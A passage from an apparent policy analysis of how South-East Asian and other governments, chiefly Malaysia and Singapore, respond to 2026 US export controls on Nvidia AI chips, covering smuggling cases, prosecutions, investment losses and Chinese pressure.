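In November 2026, it became public that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips had reached a Shanghai data centre despite the controls. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said that it had every necessary permit and the customer's signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Malaysia's own permit requirement was already in force, so whoever sent the rack on to China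 presumably broke Malaysian law as well as American rules.

The Rakyat Post also says that the government admits it has no specific law against re-exporting chips. That seems too strong, since customs officers cited a missing permit when they seized the October shipment. The ministers themselves describe a lack of information. Malaysia checks chips when they leave but keeps no complete record of who brought them in, so officials have little evidence to contradict a smuggler who declares a server as something else. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that "we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He asked Washington for a list of the buyers so that Malaysia could build a registry.

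Many data-centre operators could not provide the missing information even if they wanted to. Some only provide the building, power and cooling for customers who install their own machines, and most have signed confidentiality agreements. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that Malaysia plans to make operators disclose how many American-controlled chips they import. The government expects to introduce a wider data-centre bill in parliament in 2027, after the American deadline of 17 February for operators with large Chinese customers.

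### Where Malaysia draws the line

Malaysia has applied the American rules at home faster than it has improved its own. Two days after the Remote Access Rule came out, Johari said data centres should comply with it. When BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms, the trade ministry arranged for the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects to be told not to host the firms, lease them space or serve them. The seven include a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, so Malaysia has told its companies to refuse business from one of China's largest groups because of an American list. Britain, by contrast, ordered companies in 1982 not to comply with American sanctions on the Siberian pipeline.

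Malaysia disputed one detail, saying that only two of the three listed firms BIS placed there are Malaysian, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The third may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026) reports an interview in which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called it fair for Washington to forbid American companies to export to China. He said Malaysia would observe such conditions, but he would not let them stop it from working with Chinese investors. He repeated the point in parliament on 1 December, saying that he would reject any demand to keep companies from China or elsewhere from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets. He had already told Trump the same in Manila.

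The Remote Access Rule does not require Malaysia to restrict Chinese investment. It restricts where American chips go and who uses them, so a Chinese company can still build a factory in Penang or a data centre full of Chinese chips in Johor. Anwar could therefore refuse such restrictions and reassure Chinese investors without defying Washington. His refusal could still matter later if the United States asks for limits on Chinese ownership.

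By 6 December Anwar sounded more worried. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects of the US restrictions, and said that tens of thousands of workers would be affected. He had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped for a common position among the South-East Asian states in ASEAN.

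### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore says that it does not enforce export controls that another country adopts on its own. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to do so but would follow controls agreed internationally (Malay Mail, *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?*, 2025). Singaporean prosecutors have nevertheless brought one of the largest criminal cases outside the United States over AI servers.

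Singapore's prosecutors can bring these cases because the charges are for fraud. Before selling a controlled server, a supplier such as Dell or Supermicro asks the buyer who will use it. A buyer who answers falsely commits an offence in Singapore by deceiving the supplier. The prosecutors do not need to enforce an American rule, and they may not even need to show that the chips reached China. When they first brought charges, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that he did not know for certain whether they had gone further.

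Singapore police arrested nine people in February 2025 and charged three of them. Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies in July. On 12 November, four days before the Remote Access Rule came out, they brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports that the police have also frozen the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The main defendant, Alan Wei Zhaolun, and his companies are contesting all the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

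Shi ran two companies that allegedly bought 917 servers for more than $100 million in under a year (Fakti.bg, *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, summarising the charge sheets). That is about $110,000 a server, roughly a quarter of the price of the servers Malaysia seized. Some may therefore have held older or less powerful chips, or none from Nvidia, and the authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

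Singapore has been careful to present these cases as its own. Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip-off started the investigation and that no foreign government had asked for it. The Ministry of Home Affairs has said the same about its investigation of Megaspeed, which also began in February 2025. But a few weeks before the raids, the launch of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek had led American officials to ask whether Nvidia chips were reaching China through Singapore, which gave Singapore a reason to act before Washington asked it to.

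The sharpest disagreement between Singapore and the United States is over how little help Singapore gets from American investigators. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?* reports that Singapore had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for information about Supermicro since September 2025, and complained publicly on 12 November 2026 that it had received little. Supermicro says it has answered every request from the Singaporean authorities. Four days after the complaint, the US named Singapore as a place with a high risk of diversion.

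Singapore responded mildly to the new rule. Two ministries said on 17 November that they were studying it and exploring with American officials how to provide "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* explains that they want this access because the exemption for American companies favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators.

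### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's government is mainly worried about chip supply. Its vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that it would examine data centres that import high-end chips and act against any that re-export them, and that Thailand would have to talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming" (The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*). The central bank took a calmer view. *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports its spokeswoman saying that the US export rule bans nothing and only means more paperwork for companies.

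Thai companies had begun screening their customers before the rule came out. SIS Distribution, a large importer of computer equipment, gets about half its sales from American brands. It has turned down orders worth between a billion and ten billion baht after finding that the real user or its parent company was linked to China, according to HeadTopics' *สหรัฐฯ ปิดกั้นการเข้าถึงชิป AI ในไทยและอาเซียน*. Companies that traded with Russia but had Western sales to protect behaved the same way.

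Earlier conduct is a better guide to how Indonesia and Brazil will respond. Indonesia promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls in a joint statement on tariffs in July 2025. That November, the press reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telephone company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was an AI company in Shanghai. Nobody appeared to have broken an American rule. The data centre would have about seven times the capacity at which a licence is now required, so Indonesia also stands to lose lawful business.

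Brazil has been more willing than the others to threaten Washington, though over tariffs rather than chip controls. In 2025 the Trump administration put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil began the legal procedure to retaliate, under a law it had passed that year on foreign trade measures, but kept negotiating. In November 2025 Washington exempted beef, coffee and other foods from the tariff. Brazilian leaders may have concluded that threatening retaliation was enough. Brazil also has Chinese investment to protect, including a large data centre in the north-east for TikTok.

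### The Emirates' separate terms

BIS also requires a licence for sales to the United Arab Emirates. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that sales are exempt if they involve only organisations BIS has approved in advance. An Emirati company could in principle qualify by winning that approval, whereas a Malaysian company without an American parent would have to apply for licences however well it behaved.

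The Emirates had won better treatment by making concessions first. G42, their leading AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the Emirati government agreed with Trump to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and to align its national-security rules on technology with American ones. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Malaysia and Thailand cannot offer anything on that scale, but "trusted access" for chosen Singaporean companies could resemble the Emirati arrangement.

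### What the restrictions cost

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted RM385.7 billion (nearly $100 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, describes investors in Johor, the main data-centre state, who have stayed but now avoid projects that depend on Chinese customers.

| Country | Stake or loss | Reported by |
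|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of all approved investment | Mustaffa |
| Malaysia | Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell nearly 20% on 17 November, and YTL Power almost 10% | IBTimes UK |
| Malaysia | Growth in 2027 up to 0.19 percentage points lower, in a bank's worst case | The Straits Times |
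| Thailand | Three data-centre and hosting projects worth 913 billion baht, approved in May 2026 | The Thaiger |
| Thailand | 38.4% of approved data-centre capacity linked to China | HeadTopics |

CIMB, the Malaysian bank in the third row, assumes in its worst case a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss looks small beside the investment figures partly because much data-centre spending goes on imported servers, which add little to the country's output. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

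CIMB may have been too optimistic about the construction. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never be built, because operators had reserved much of it for Chinese clients. He is only one anonymous source, but the bank also published its estimate on 19 November, a week before the news about Nvidia's shipments.

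On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. According to the Thaiger's account of that report, nobody knew how long the pause would last. For now, the pause may affect more companies than the rule does, because even a Thai company that could have got a licence gets no servers. Banks similarly cut off legitimate customers when they de-risk. Contractors in Bangkok told UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制* that some possible projects had stopped, although a Japanese operator there expected no direct effect on the industry.

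### Retaliation, and pressure from China

The responses of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are all at step 0 or step 1 of the response scale. The governments have promised to comply and asked for talks, and Anwar has protested in advance against demands that might follow. Singapore's investigation involving Supermicro, an American company, is police work that began long before the rule, so it does not count as a response against a named firm. Washington made the step 3 move, and none of these three governments has matched it.

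China has pressed Malaysia at least once. In October 2025 Anwar and Trump signed a trade agreement in which Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. A month later China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials it had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement and asked them to consider Malaysia's long-term interests. The ministry had warned in April 2025 that it would take countermeasures against any country that made a deal with Washington at China's expense.

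In November 2026, however, Anwar said that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's relations or technology arrangements with the United States. He may have meant only the new rule, and he gave the interview before he met Xi in Shenzhen. He also has a reason to play down complaints from either side, since he wants good relations with both. MOFCOM's 2025 objection still counts as a protest, but it was much milder than what Canada faced after arresting Meng Wanzhou.

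China has good reasons to be gentle with Malaysia. Malaysia approved about RM38 billion of investment by Chinese companies in the first nine months of 2026, and some Chinese companies rent computing power there. Trade penalties would damage a government that has publicly promised to keep welcoming Chinese companies. The instruction about Alibaba's subsidiary tests China's restraint more than any earlier Malaysian action, because it takes business away from a prominent Chinese company.

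### Why they comply

Dependence on American chips is the obvious explanation for these governments' cooperation. No other supplier can fill the data centres they have approved, and BIS considers a government's cooperation when deciding on licences. Kirida's remark about making sure the chips arrive fits this explanation. Singapore's case is less clear. Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue in one quarter to customers there, but a minister told parliament that chips delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore has more at stake as a place where companies sign contracts and keep accounts than as a user of chips, and a reputation for smuggling would threaten that business.

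Governments may also comply to avoid being singled out for harsher measures. In Lowyat.NET's *Anwar: Malaysia Won't Accept US Chip Curbs On Non-American Investments*, Johari gives this reason himself, saying that Malaysia must cooperate to protect its trade with the United States, to which it exported goods worth RM233 billion in 2025. BIS has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and Washington was already proposing tariffs of up to 18% on goods from 14 economies, according to *Malaysia từ chối yêu cầu của Mỹ hạn chế đầu tư* from Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV.

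A rough comparison shows why that threat would matter so much. Malaysia's economy produces about RM2 trillion a year, so CIMB's worst case for the chip rule is a loss of about RM4 billion. If an American import restriction cut Malaysia's exports to the United States by 4%, the country would lose RM9.3 billion in sales. If half of that was value added in Malaysia and the rest was imported parts, the loss would be nearly RM5 billion, more than CIMB's worst case.

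The timing supports the same conclusion for Malaysia. It introduced its permits while it might still have stayed off an American list, an effort that failed in November 2026. A listed country already faces a licence requirement, so if it keeps cooperating, it must either fear a further penalty or want its licences approved. Johari stressed trade more than licences, which suggests that Malaysia would keep cooperating for some time even if it needed fewer American chips.

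### Chinese chips and signs of resentment

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI servers, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. A week before the announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might break American export rules. Huawei was also struggling to make enough of the chips for customers in China. A Malaysian data centre that switched to Huawei would have got fewer and weaker chips, and might have lost access to Nvidia's.

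Malaysia has not excluded Chinese chips, though. Johari has pointed out that the American rule does not cover chips from other countries. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia should be ready to negotiate over chip production with China, Germany and France as well as the United States, and agreed that it should depend less on chips, AI and data centres for growth (Malaysiakini's *Pelaburan cip bukan hak eksklusif AS, M'sia enggan sisih China*). Russia's neighbours reacted in much the same way to the sanctions on Russia. Chinese companies that lose access to American chips in Johor may eventually bring in Chinese ones, once Huawei has enough to spare.

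Some transit governments also resent American pressure. Anwar has said that foreign investors who want Malaysia's help in protecting their supply chains will have to pay for it. Singapore, which usually prefers to settle disputes quietly, complained publicly about the FBI. The unequal treatment of local and American data centres could cause more trouble than either of these, because it gives operators in every listed country the same grievance, which has nothing to do with smuggling. If BIS is slow to issue licences, American cloud companies will take customers from Malaysian and Singaporean firms that are still waiting for theirs.

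That grievance would be a natural basis for Anwar's common ASEAN position, which would make it harder for Washington to deal with each government separately. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, but it is already negotiating access for its own companies. If it gets terms like the Emirates', it will have less reason to argue for the others.
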